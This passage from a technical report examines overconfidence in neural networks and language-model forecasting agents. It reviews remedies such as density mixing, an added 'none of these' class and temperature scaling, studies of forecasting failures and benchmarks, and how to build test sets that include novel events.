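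Meinke and Hein obtained a guarantee by mixing the network's answer with an even split between the classes:

p(class | x) = [f × p_in(x) + (1/M) × p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)]

Here f is the network's own probability for the class and M is the number of classes. The density p_in(x) measures how common inputs like x are in the training data, and p_out(x) does the same for a large, varied collection of other images. Suppose a ten-class network is 99.99% confident. If the two densities are equal, the reported confidence is 55%. If p_in is a thousandth of p_out, it is 10.1%. Like the constant of 0.1 in the previous section's analogue forecasts, the second term dominates when the case has no close match.

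For this to work, p_in has to decrease faster than p_out away from the training data. Meinke and Hein build each density from 100 bell curves and keep every curve in p_out wider than every curve in p_in. This lets them calculate a distance from the training data beyond which confidence is provably close to 1/M, and guarantee low confidence throughout a neighbourhood of a chosen point. They searched such neighbourhoods around noise images for confident answers from their own method and nine alternatives. Their method gave none on any of five datasets, while each alternative failed on at least one.

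Meinke and Hein's method raised the test error rate by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points on four of the five datasets, and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. Their conclusion that it doesn't reduce test accuracy is nearly true for every dataset except CIFAR-100. The increase in error must come from the way they train the network, because the mixing formula never changes which class gets the highest probability.

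Rashid and colleagues add an extra class, "none of these", that is certain to have the highest probability far from the data. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the network's internal features. The ordinary logits use the features themselves, so the extra logit eventually outgrows them. In the example with logits 0.3t + 1 and 0.1t + 2, suppose the extra class has the logit 0.01t² − 4. At t = 20, the first class still has a probability of 95%. At t = 50, the three logits are 16, 7 and 21, so the extra class has a probability of 99.3%.

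Rashid and colleagues prove that with this extra class, confidence in an original class cannot tend to 100% far from the data, and that in a ReLU network the extra class eventually gets the highest confidence in almost every direction. They tested the method on noise multiplied by 10,000, with a cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar images. Ordinary networks accepted at least 99% of the noise as familiar, while the new method accepted none. An extra class with an ordinary logit was unreliable, with results that varied widely between training runs.

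How much accuracy drops depends on how the developer adds the class. Training a new network with it from scratch lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.3% to 71.9%, whereas adding it to an already trained network and fine-tuning gave 76.8%. The table compares the error rates of the three remedies. The baseline error rates differ because the studies used different networks.

| Remedy | Guarantee far from the data | CIFAR-10 error, before and after | CIFAR-100 error, before and after |
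|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training with search (Hein and colleagues) | None | 8.9%, 8.4% | 32.0%, 32.2% |
| Mixing by density (Meinke and Hein) | Confidence close to 1/M | 5.6%, 5.8% | 23.3%, 25.9% |
| Added class, from scratch (Rashid and colleagues) | Added class wins | 5.1%, 6.5% | 22.7%, 28.1% |
| Added class, fine-tuned (Rashid and colleagues) | Added class wins | 5.1%, 5.5% | 22.7%, 23.2% |

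Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible parameter settings, can also limit confidence far from the data. Fitting a density to the network's internal features can do the same. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond, relies on a proof that such a density falls to zero along almost every ray, because the features also grow without limit.

A guarantee about remote inputs is weak evidence of how a method handles less extreme ones. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, a density method of this kind rejected all the remote noise, but with the network trained on CIFAR-100 it accepted 66% of unfamiliar images from more realistic tests. The added-class method, trained from scratch, accepted only 26%. But when the unfamiliar images were CIFAR-10 photographs, it accepted 80.5%, slightly more than an ordinary network did. When novelty is likely to be subtle, results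 on subtle novelty are therefore a better basis for choosing a remedy than the strength of its theorem.

### Drift towards a constant answer

Networks often become *less* confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions tend to move towards one constant answer as inputs become less familiar. This answer is usually close to the best constant, the answer that would minimize average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, the best constant is the set of class frequencies in the training data. For a network that predicts a quantity with an error range, it is the average and spread of outcomes in the training data.

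The tests used eight datasets. Image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs received corrupted versions, sketches or artistic renditions. Others received images from the same broad classes but different subclasses, or household objects in a new visual style. Two networks that predict quantities received blurred faces and skin images from patients in other countries. The only text dataset consisted of Amazon reviews by new users.

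To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means it can't tell them apart, and 1 means it always can. They then measured how far the network's predictions were from the best constant. As the unfamiliarity score rose, the predictions moved closer to that constant, for both convolutional networks and transformers and for three training losses. They acknowledge that a group of training images sharing some feature would also score highly, because it would be easy to tell from the rest, even though the network handles those images well.

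One explanation for why confidence can fall on unfamiliar inputs is that they produce weak internal signals. Training tunes each layer's weights to a limited set of patterns. The features of an unfamiliar input match those patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and the biases determine more of the output. Suppose a familiar photograph produces a difference of 5 between the logits of two equally common classes, for a confidence of 99.3%. If an unfamiliar photograph produces a signal a tenth as strong, the difference is 0.5 and confidence falls to 62%.

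Several measurements support this account. In networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10, the signals in later layers shrank as Kang and colleagues rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. When the signal was removed, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant. Networks that predict a quantity also gave wider error ranges for unfamiliar inputs, which wouldn't happen if all their outputs were shrinking. A theorem for a simplified type of ReLU network shows how easily signals can collapse when they leave a narrow set of directions, but it doesn't prove that this happens for every unfamiliar input.

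Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Digits that they had altered to fool the network produced stronger signals than normal digits and moved predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise did the same to a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, although blur had the expected effect. The age estimates rose with the noise, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise strengthened a pattern that the network relied on.

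The evidence for text is also weaker than it looks, because Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified. They did this to make the shift larger. But classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this selection alone could bring predictions closer to the constant.

### Which pattern to expect

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of change. Hein and colleagues' theorem is about making an input larger, which eventually strengthens the signals that favour one class. Most of Kang and colleagues' tests keep pixel values in their usual range but blur or replace the patterns the network has learned to recognize, which weakens the signals. The theorem is probably more relevant to a forecaster that uses a few numerical variables, when one of them passes its previous record. A classifier of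 photographs or other inputs with many features is more likely to drift towards a constant prediction.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also argues that both results are correct in their own settings. It gives three reasons why some networks settle on a constant: softmax probabilities can't exceed 1, normalization limits the signals, and the signals from distant inputs with many features weaken until little remains except the biases. The softmax limit doesn't explain why the two results differ, because a probability that can't exceed 1 can still approach it. Normalization can't be the whole explanation either, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without it. The third reason is the most convincing.

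How far an input is from the training data matters, as well as how it differs. Rashid and colleagues plot the confidence of a network trained to give low confidence on a set of unfamiliar examples. Its confidence first falls as inputs move away from the training data, then rises again much farther out. Someone who tested only at moderate distances would conclude that the network's confidence stays low on unfamiliar inputs.

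Predictions can also drift towards the constant without reaching it. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test photographs and 80.0% on house numbers. This fall is in the direction that Kang and colleagues describe, and it was large enough to help detect the new images. But confidence was still far too high. A house number belongs to none of the ten classes, so every answer was wrong, and the best constant prediction would have had a confidence of 10%.

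Neither result protects against concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, because familiar inputs still produce strong signals. Signals can also stay strong when a network maps an unfamiliar input onto the internal features of a familiar one, which is called feature collapse.

The experiments also leave current large models mostly untested. Kang and colleagues' only text model was DistilBERT, a transformer that is tiny by 2026 standards, and the theorem excludes the normalization that language models use. *Exactness at Inference* compares the two results by argument and doesn't test them on newer designs.

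### When the constant is itself confident

Kang and colleagues describe the best constant as a cautious answer. That description is accurate when the classes are about equally common, but it can be badly wrong for rare events. Suppose a model forecasts floods daily, and floods occurred on 1% of the days in its training data. The best constant is a 1% chance of a flood, or 99% confidence that there will be no flood. This is an inference from Kang and colleagues' finding, as none of their tests involved forecasting rare events.

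The 99% forecast of no flood is well calibrated if floods are as rare on unfamiliar days as on others, but unusual weather may be what causes floods. If floods follow half of the unfamiliar days, a model that has drifted to this constant forecast will predict one flood per hundred such days when there are about fifty.

Such a failure would also be hard to notice. *Exactness at Inference* argues that a drift to the constant can be more dangerous than a runaway prediction because a plausible number raises less suspicion. A forecast of 1% looks the same as the forecast for a quiet day, so the people who rely on it can't tell whether the model has detected safe conditions or failed to detect anything.

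The constant also depends on how developers prepare the data. When an event is rare, they often balance the training set so that half the cases are positive. By the same reasoning, the model's predictions would then drift towards 50% on unfamiliar days, causing many false alarms if floods remained rare. It helps to work out the constant before relying on this drift as a safeguard.

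## Language models that forecast from historical patterns

Large language models can answer questions about future events in ordinary English, such as whether the European Union will amend its sanctions on Iran before the end of the year. Many of these forecasters are agents that search for news and use other tools over several steps before giving a probability. They also write out their reasoning, which may include reasons why the past is a poor guide to the event in question. In some documented failures, an agent wrote down such a reason and then forecast that the old pattern would continue.

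### Patterns that had run their course

FutureSearch's blog post *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* gives a clear example of overconfidence in an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Council of the EU had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. The agent had to estimate the chance of another amendment between 15 October and 31 December. It gave 95% in both of two runs, but the next amendment came in March 2026.

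FutureSearch explains that the earlier amendments had been building up to a mid-October deadline. A comprehensive package in September met that deadline and left no reason for further action before the new year. The agent mentioned the package, the deadline and the possibility that further action had become less urgent in its notes. But in its rationale, it dismissed a long pause because that "contradicts established patterns".

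There was reason to doubt the 95% forecast even without knowing about the deadline. The four amendments were about 2.3 months apart on average, and the question covered 2.5 months. If amendments arrive at that rate but at random times, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−2.5/2.33), or about 66%. A forecast of 95% makes sense only if the Council amended on a fairly regular schedule, and four dates are weak evidence of that.

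The same agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its official value between 15 October and the end of 2025. The peso had just lost 6.5% in five days. A midterm election was due on 26 October, and the governing party was ahead. The party won, the peso rose by roughly 10% the next day, and it ended the year only about 5% below its 15 October value. According to FutureSearch, the agent mistook a panic for a stable trend.

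These forecasts scored much worse than a forecast of 50% would have, with Brier scores of 0.90 and 0.72 compared with 0.25. But FutureSearch picked them from a collection of failures. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on one in twenty of its 95% forecasts, so anyone who searches a long enough record will find cases like these. FutureSearch reports seeing this error more often than its opposite, but doesn't give a rate for either. It also sells a forecasting service, so it has a stake in how forecasting agents are judged.

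### One forecast, two diagnoses

FutureSearch has explained another of the agent's failures in two different ways. The agent gave only a 25% chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw at least 1.3 million ballots, and more than 2 million people voted. The post on historical patterns attributes the error to the agent's reliance on the fact that no mayoral election since 2001 had reached 1.3 million. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) reports that the agent worked out the right answer but didn't trust it. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million ballots cast in the primary by 1.22, the historical ratio of general-election to primary turnout, and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast 25%.

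The calculation doesn't support Schwarz's reading very well. An estimate of 1.34 million is 3% above the threshold, so it justifies a probability only slightly above 50%. The ratio of 1.22 was also a historical pattern, and it didn't hold either, since the true ratio was at least 1.8. The agent was right to distrust the ratio, but it expected the error to be in the other direction.

Schwarz gives other examples from expert forecasters' audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts. The agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto, although it had described how that could happen and cited a precedent in its rationale. The Council did so in November. The agent also gave a 10% chance that the US or Venezuelan government would confirm direct contact with the other, and Donald Trump called Nicolás Maduro that month.

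An 8% forecast means 92% confidence that the event won't happen, so these were confident mistakes. But Schwarz calls them underconfident because the agent gave too little weight to its own analysis. His list also includes the peso forecast, which he criticizes for covering the election in a single bullet point. The two posts therefore suggest different remedies: relying less on history, or trusting the agent's analysis more. Deciding between them would require checking the calibration of all the agent's forecasts or running an experiment that varies one factor at a time.

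### Growth that ends

The best experiment of this kind tests whether more capable models make worse forecasts when accelerating growth suddenly stops. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) evaluated 29 models from seven providers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). They calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is +1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

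Each forecast consisted of five quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value the outcome should fall below nine times out of ten.

The first test, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), used simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations grow, trade and fight. Computer players play the game to turn 60. The language model then receives a report on the state of play and forecasts quantities such as a civilization's treasury or number of cities at 30-turn intervals up to turn 270. Since the games are new, their outcomes cannot have been in any model's training data.

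At turn 90, more capable models forecast better, with a correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy. By turn 270, the correlation was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). It was negative for all four quantities that often collapse (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), but positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score, which rarely declines for long.

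The games alone are fairly weak evidence. At turn 270, the treasury was the only quantity with a statistically significant correlation of its own, and it fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases. Without the treasury, the overall correlation shrank to −0.26 and was not significant. The 330 questions at each horizon also seem to come from only 11 games, the number Lee and colleagues list. Merrill and colleagues' intervals account for uncertainty about the choice of models but not the choice of games.

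A test on synthetic epidemics isolates the cause better. It used 50 series of daily infections generated from a standard epidemic model, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Infections grow exponentially until a public-health intervention cuts transmission by 30–70%. The language models saw the first 60 days, all before the intervention, as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62.

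On series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. On series with a permanent drop, the correlation was +0.70. One of the paper's appendices calls the linear result null, which doesn't match the reported figures, but either way, more capable models did not do worse. For them to do worse, the growth before the crash has to accelerate.

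Merrill and colleagues did not test models on accelerating growth that doesn't end, because they thought this would add little. But such a test would show how much a capable model gains from bold extrapolation when growth continues, which a user would have to weigh against the loss when growth stops.

### The upper quantile

The worst errors come from the 90% quantile. A capable model detects exponential growth and raises its upper quantiles to follow the curve, while its 10% quantile hardly moves. In the games, the correlation for the 90% quantile alone fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270.

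The pinball loss, which scores a single quantile, shows how this can dominate the result. For the 90% quantile q and outcome y, it is

0.9 × (y − q) if y is above q, and 0.1 × (q − y) if y is below q

If 100 people fall ill in a week, a forecast with a 90% quantile of 1,000 has a pinball loss of 0.1 × (1,000 − 100) = 90 at that quantile. If the quantile is 100,000, the loss is 9,990. Each case of overestimation adds only 0.1 to the loss, but the total has no upper limit. CRPS combines the pinball losses for all quantiles, so a few enormous overestimates can outweigh many good forecasts.

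To find out what makes the errors grow, Merrill and colleagues also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Here the models continued the number sequence instead of stating quantiles. On 100 synthetic epidemics, post-training made CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It did so in none of the cases with steady linear growth. Even with the most extreme results removed, the larger post-trained model's average CRPS was about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ daily infections, in a simulated population of at most one million. The models' input contained only the numbers, with nothing to indicate that limit.

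### Real epidemics, houses and currencies

The table shows the correlations at long horizons. Positive values mean that more capable models did better. The last column shows how much the correlation rose when the prompt named the kind of data, in some cases for a slightly different set of models.

| Data | Correlation of capability with accuracy | Change when the prompt named the domain |
|---|---|---|
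| Simulated games, turn 270 | −0.42 | – |
| Synthetic epidemics | −0.62 | +0.24 |
| Linear growth with a drop | +0.61 | – |
| Measles, 16 weeks | −0.42 | +0.36 |
| COVID-19, 60 countries | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| House prices, 19 US cities | −0.67 | +0.86 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| Influenza, 2 datasets | +0.14 and +0.22 | – |

Merrill and colleagues chose data series for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation in which the trend had broken. The housing data stop in December 2005, just before the US bubble burst. These tests confirm that the effect occurs outside simulations, but they can't show how often a forecaster would encounter it.

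Measles provides better evidence because Merrill and colleagues used every US season with adequate data from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. That gave 1,339 series, each covering one state and season. The models saw the first 12 weeks of a season. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64), but this advantage was gone by eight weeks, and by 16 weeks they did worse. The size of the reversal depends partly on which models are in the sample. Without three models from Mistral, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks to about −0.20, which isn't statistically significant.

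There was no reversal for influenza, either in modern surveillance data or in epidemics from 1919 to 1951. The correlations were slightly positive but not significant, and the historical test had only seven models. This is evidence against a general problem with disease data. It also complicates the proposed explanation, since influenza cases accelerate and then fall too. Merrill and colleagues point out that even the most explosive influenza epidemics had a median overshoot of only threefold, far less than the worst measles outbreaks. If that is why there was no reversal, accelerating growth and a break aren't enough to cause one, and the size of the overshoot also matters.

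### Wider ranges, larger errors

More capable models did worse even though they gave wider ranges, so this isn't the usual kind of overconfidence. The share of outcomes that fell below their 90% quantiles was also closer to 90%. Averaged over all models, only 61% of game outcomes at turn 270 fell below the 90% quantile, and only 21% of measles outcomes at 16 weeks did. Most measles forecasts were too low, and more capable models corrected part of that error.

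Merrill and colleagues attribute the high measles scores to the many routine seasons in which cases stayed far below the raised quantile. This explanation is incomplete, because 79% of outcomes were above the 90% quantile. The averages are probably high because a minority of forecasts were extreme overestimates. Three models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the Mistral models scored about 400. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its subtitle, *More Capable Language Models Make Worse Forecasts When It Matters Most*. A capable model may give better ranges in most seasons and still be the wrong choice for someone whose losses grow with the size of the error.

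The newest model in the study is Claude Opus 4.6, so the study doesn't show whether later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have the same problem.

### Why the Brier score misses the problem

When Merrill and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models forecast better by the Brier score, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and skill. To rule out an effect of the question format, they also converted the quantile forecasts of the four collapsible quantities into probabilities of exceeding the median outcome. For these same forecasts, the correlation was +0.50 when skill was measured by the Brier score and −0.51 when it was measured by CRPS.

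A Brier score for one threshold doesn't measure how far above it a forecast goes. Suppose two models both give a 20% chance of more than 1,000 measles cases, and there are 500. Both get a Brier score of 0.2² = 0.04. But if their 90% quantiles are 2,000 and 2 million, their pinball losses at that quantile are 150 and 199,950. Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. For measles, Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds across the range of outcomes, and more capable models had better Brier scores at every one.

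The right score depends on the decision. The Brier score suits a hospital that will open an extra ward if cases pass 1,000, because it measures how good the forecast probability is for that threshold. A hospital that buys supplies in proportion to the forecast needs to know about the 2 million.

### Extending a trend or matching an episode

The measles forecasts failed by extending a trend, which is almost the opposite of matching an outbreak to past ones. Someone who compared a new outbreak with earlier ones would expect it to peak, because every earlier outbreak did. An extended trend can also go far beyond every past outcome, while a plain average of similar outbreaks stays within their range.

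The FutureSearch cases include both kinds of error. The Iran forecast repeated an old interval and the turnout forecast assumed that an old ceiling would hold, while the peso forecast extended a recent fall. More attention to history might have improved the peso forecast, since panics often reverse, but the turnout forecast already relied too heavily on history.

If the epidemic failures come from too little use of past episodes, describing what the numbers represent should help, and it usually did. For COVID-19, naming the country and starting date raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, one sentence identifying the numbers as cases of a communicable disease raised it from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks. But a country and date may also help a model recall what happened, so the COVID-19 result could reflect recall of the outcome as well as better forecasting.

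Naming the domain had no effect on forecasts of hyperinflation, although four models identified the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly what was happening in each economy. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilize them and then wrote "But following the trend...". Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. As in the Iran case, the agent stated the reason for doubt, but its forecast barely reflected it. Merrill and colleagues cannot explain why naming the domain works in some cases and not in this one.

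### How language models compare with skilled humans

Despite these failures, AI systems have strong overall results. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its dataset questions come from time series such as share prices and economic statistics, and its market questions from prediction platforms. In April 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

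By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, a first for AI. This was earlier than the institute's central estimate of November 2026 for parity, given in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. But a July estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* still had the best humans ahead, with parity about six months away.

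The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty and acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving but are still compared with the superforecasters' 2024 predictions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter, but the objection is sound. "Statistically indistinguishable" also means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

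The institute that runs ForecastBench considers its market questions important because they often require judgement about novel, one-off events. But ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 forecasters on the leaderboard as of 11 August and found that 442 had done worse than the price they received. None had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. A model could therefore score well by repeating the price, so a good score on these questions doesn't show that it can judge novel events for itself.

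ForecastBench would also not detect the runaway quantiles in Merrill and colleagues' study, because it scores only the probabilities given to yes-or-no events. The institute plans to add quantile questions in autumn 2026.

### Worse than 50% on a quarter of the questions

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight agents on FABench, a set of 287 yes-or-no questions about what would happen after 1 July 2026. The agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could search only material published before that date, and their search results excluded market prices. On the 54 questions with a matching prediction market, the leading agents were about as accurate as the market price, and the best three scored slightly better.

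Accuracy across the whole benchmark was modest. A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, and the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 0.17. On 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the agents' average Brier score was worse than 0.25 both with and without search. On 28 of those, no agent beat the constant forecast.

That figure doesn't prove overconfidence. A forecaster who is 75% sure of every answer and right three times in four is perfectly calibrated, yet does worse on a quarter of the questions than a forecast of 50% would. Expected calibration error (ECE) is better evidence, and it varied widely. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but their ECEs were 0.058 and 0.110. But ECE doesn't show whether the probabilities were too extreme or too cautious.

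One question was whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% in July. Without search, the models extended a long series of unchanged rates and put the probability of another hold at 60% to 83%. With search, they found the committee's split vote, the governor's guidance and rising inflation, and none put it above 30%. The bank raised the rate, so the current evidence had improved their forecasts.

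Search can also lead agents to a bad analogue. When asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by mid-September, the agents found the timeline for a gold coin, which takes months to produce. They applied it to every Trump coin and lowered their probabilities, missing a one-dollar coin that the Mint released on a faster schedule. For the opening weekend of Disney's live-action *Moana*, the agents relied on industry forecasts. These were all too high, so consulting more of them would not have helped, and the agents gave the film a 72% to 99% chance of passing a threshold that it missed by over $13 million.

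Search moved 41 questions from worse than 50% to 50% or better, and moved 11 the other way. Wang and colleagues traced only eight questions in detail, so the cases show kinds of failure but not how common each kind is.

### Which remedies work

Search has worked best of the remedies tested so far, since it made all eight agents more accurate. Changes to the prompt have had mixed results. When Merrill and colleagues added a warning that "the current trend may or may not continue", the correlation weakened from −0.67 to −0.26 for house prices, but it changed little for hyperinflation (−0.59 to −0.50) and worsened slightly for COVID-19 (−0.54 to −0.60). Naming the domain worked much better, except for hyperinflation.

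Asking an agent for a base rate could help or harm its forecast. A base rate would show that epidemics end, but in the Iran case it misled the agent. Asking for counterfactuals, or ways the forecast could fail, might change little, because the agent had already described a scenario in which no amendment came and then dismissed it. These are inferences from individual cases, not measured effects of such prompts. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) considers more broadly when an agent should retrieve information, reason, defer to an outside forecast or rely on structured historical evidence.

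Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation, but not errors that every run shares. Wang and colleagues averaged each agent's forecasts from two runs, one that searched an archive and one that searched the web. The averaged forecasts scored about half a point higher than a typical single run on FABench's accuracy scale, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. On this measure, averaging can never do worse than the mean of the two runs' scores, so the small gain implies that the runs mostly made the same errors. In the Iran case, both runs gave 95%, so averaging them changed nothing.

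*Probes* are meant to recover information that a model's stated confidence leaves out. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, to estimate whether the model's answer is right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two general models and an eight-billion-parameter forecasting model from Eternis, a company that took part in the study. The probes' probabilities had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the models' stated confidence.

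In the same study, Sarfati and colleagues found a possible reason why written doubts may not affect a forecast. They removed news articles that had influenced the model's predictions. In 23% of the cases with a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning didn't. The probes tracked these changes much more closely than the written reasoning did, and predicted their direction 84% of the time. In a larger version of the model, the answer and confidence were mostly settled before the reasoning began. If that is true of other models, a prompt that only adds reasoning may have little effect on the final forecast.

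Probes require access to a model's activations, which companies with closed models rarely give to customers. A low expected calibration error (ECE) alone doesn't prove that a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones. Probes are also trained on forecasts whose outcomes are already known, so they may be overconfident about events unlike those in their training data.

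## Testing a predictor on events unlike its past

A predictor that does well on familiar cases may still be overconfident on novel ones. Checking for this requires test cases unlike the training data. Developers often build a test set by holding back a random share of their records, which gives them very few such cases.

### Building the test set

Suppose a developer has twenty years of daily river levels and wants to test a flood forecaster. With a random split, most test days have the day before and the day after in the training set, so the network can do well by filling in small gaps. The developer can remove this advantage by splitting the data by time, training on the first fourteen years, using the next two to choose settings and testing on the last four.

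The last four years may still resemble the first fourteen. To be sure of some novelty, the developer can hold out whole episodes or regimes, such as one great flood, one recession or one epidemic season. Holding out half an episode isn't enough, because the network may learn from the other half how high the river rose. When episodes are scarce, the developer can repeat the test, holding out a different one each time. If the held-out flood happened in year eight, the network will have trained on later years, so the test shows how it handles an unfamiliar kind of event but not what it would have forecast at the time.

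The next step is to remove anything that gives away the answer, such as duplicate records and figures revised after the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a model tested on the year 2000 may be given numbers that no investor had at the time.

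The developer then groups the test cases by their distance from the training data, such as the distance to the tenth-closest training case. The developer should fix the groups before looking at the outcomes, because picking out cases that ended in a surprise makes even a calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Grouping by distance doesn't detect concept shift, where familiar inputs start to lead to different outcomes, so it helps to group the cases by period as well. For each group, the report should give the number of cases, the average confidence, the accuracy and a proper score.

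### Why a pooled figure misleads

Good average calibration can hide overconfidence on a few novel cases. Suppose a test set has 950 familiar cases, with average confidence and accuracy both at 0.95, and 50 novel cases, with average confidence of 0.98 and accuracy of 0.55. The gap of 0.43 on the novel cases adds only 0.05 × 0.43, or about 0.02, to the pooled expected calibration error (ECE). A predictor that is overconfident by 0.02 on every case would have about the same pooled ECE but would be far safer to use on novel events.

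Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If accuracy on the familiar cases were 0.973 instead of 0.95, the predictor would be slightly underconfident on them. With ten equal bins, all 1,000 cases fall into the 0.9 to 1 bin. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin would both be about 0.95, so the ECE would be close to zero.

The pooled figure also depends on how common novel cases are in the test set. If half of next year's cases were novel, the same predictor would have an ECE of about 0.22. Working this out in advance requires separate figures for each group, not just the pooled 0.02.

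### What a few events can prove

Novel events are rare, so they are usually the smallest group in a test, even though they matter most. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of 20 events and 14 of them happen. If the forecaster were calibrated and the events were independent, 14 or fewer would happen only about 1% of the time, so this result is strong evidence of overconfidence. If there were only 5 such events and 3 happened, the corresponding probability would be about 8%. That is much weaker evidence, even though a smaller share of the events happened (60% instead of 70%).

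A good result on a few events is weak evidence that a forecaster is calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives events a 90% chance, but they happen only 70% of the time. There is a 17% chance that five out of five such events will happen. A tester might call a forecaster overconfident only if a calibrated one would do at least that badly less than 5% of the time. With this rule, the tester would detect the overconfidence 76% of the time with 20 events, but only 16% of the time with five.

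ECE also tends to be higher in small groups by chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives every event 90% will have an average ECE of about 0.05 in groups of 20 and 0.12 in groups of five. A higher ECE for a small novel group than for a large familiar one is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. Average confidence minus accuracy, with its sign kept, doesn't have this bias. For the 50 novel cases above, that difference was 0.43, with a margin of error of about 0.14, which is too large to be explained by chance.

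These calculations assume that the events are independent, but forecasts about the same episode are often wrong together. If 20 forecasts all depend only on whether one epidemic peaks early, a calibrated forecaster who gives each of them 90% will get all 20 wrong 10% of the time. The number of separate episodes therefore matters as much as the number of forecasts.

### Temperature scaling

If a test shows that a classifier is overconfident, the simplest correction is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature τ, before applying softmax:

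pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of 2 reduces confidence from 84.4% to 62.9%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Without changing the network, the developer chooses the temperature τ that gives the best average logarithmic score on a validation set, which is a set of cases with known outcomes.

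Guo and colleagues suggest why networks need such a correction. Once a network classifies almost all its training cases correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one of their runs, the network overfitted the logarithmic score, and its probabilities got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks also had a higher ECE, although Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown that size was the cause.

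Temperature scaling assumes that the validation and test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. It can fail on novel events because it applies the same temperature to every case. Suppose the 950 familiar and 50 novel cases each have two possible answers. The familiar cases are already calibrated at 95% confidence, so they need a temperature of 1. The novel ones need a temperature of about 19 to lower confidence from 98% to 55%, but that would also lower confidence on the familiar cases to 54%. A developer who fits the temperature mostly on familiar cases will get a value close to 1, which leaves confidence on the novel ones almost unchanged.

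### Calibration as images get worse

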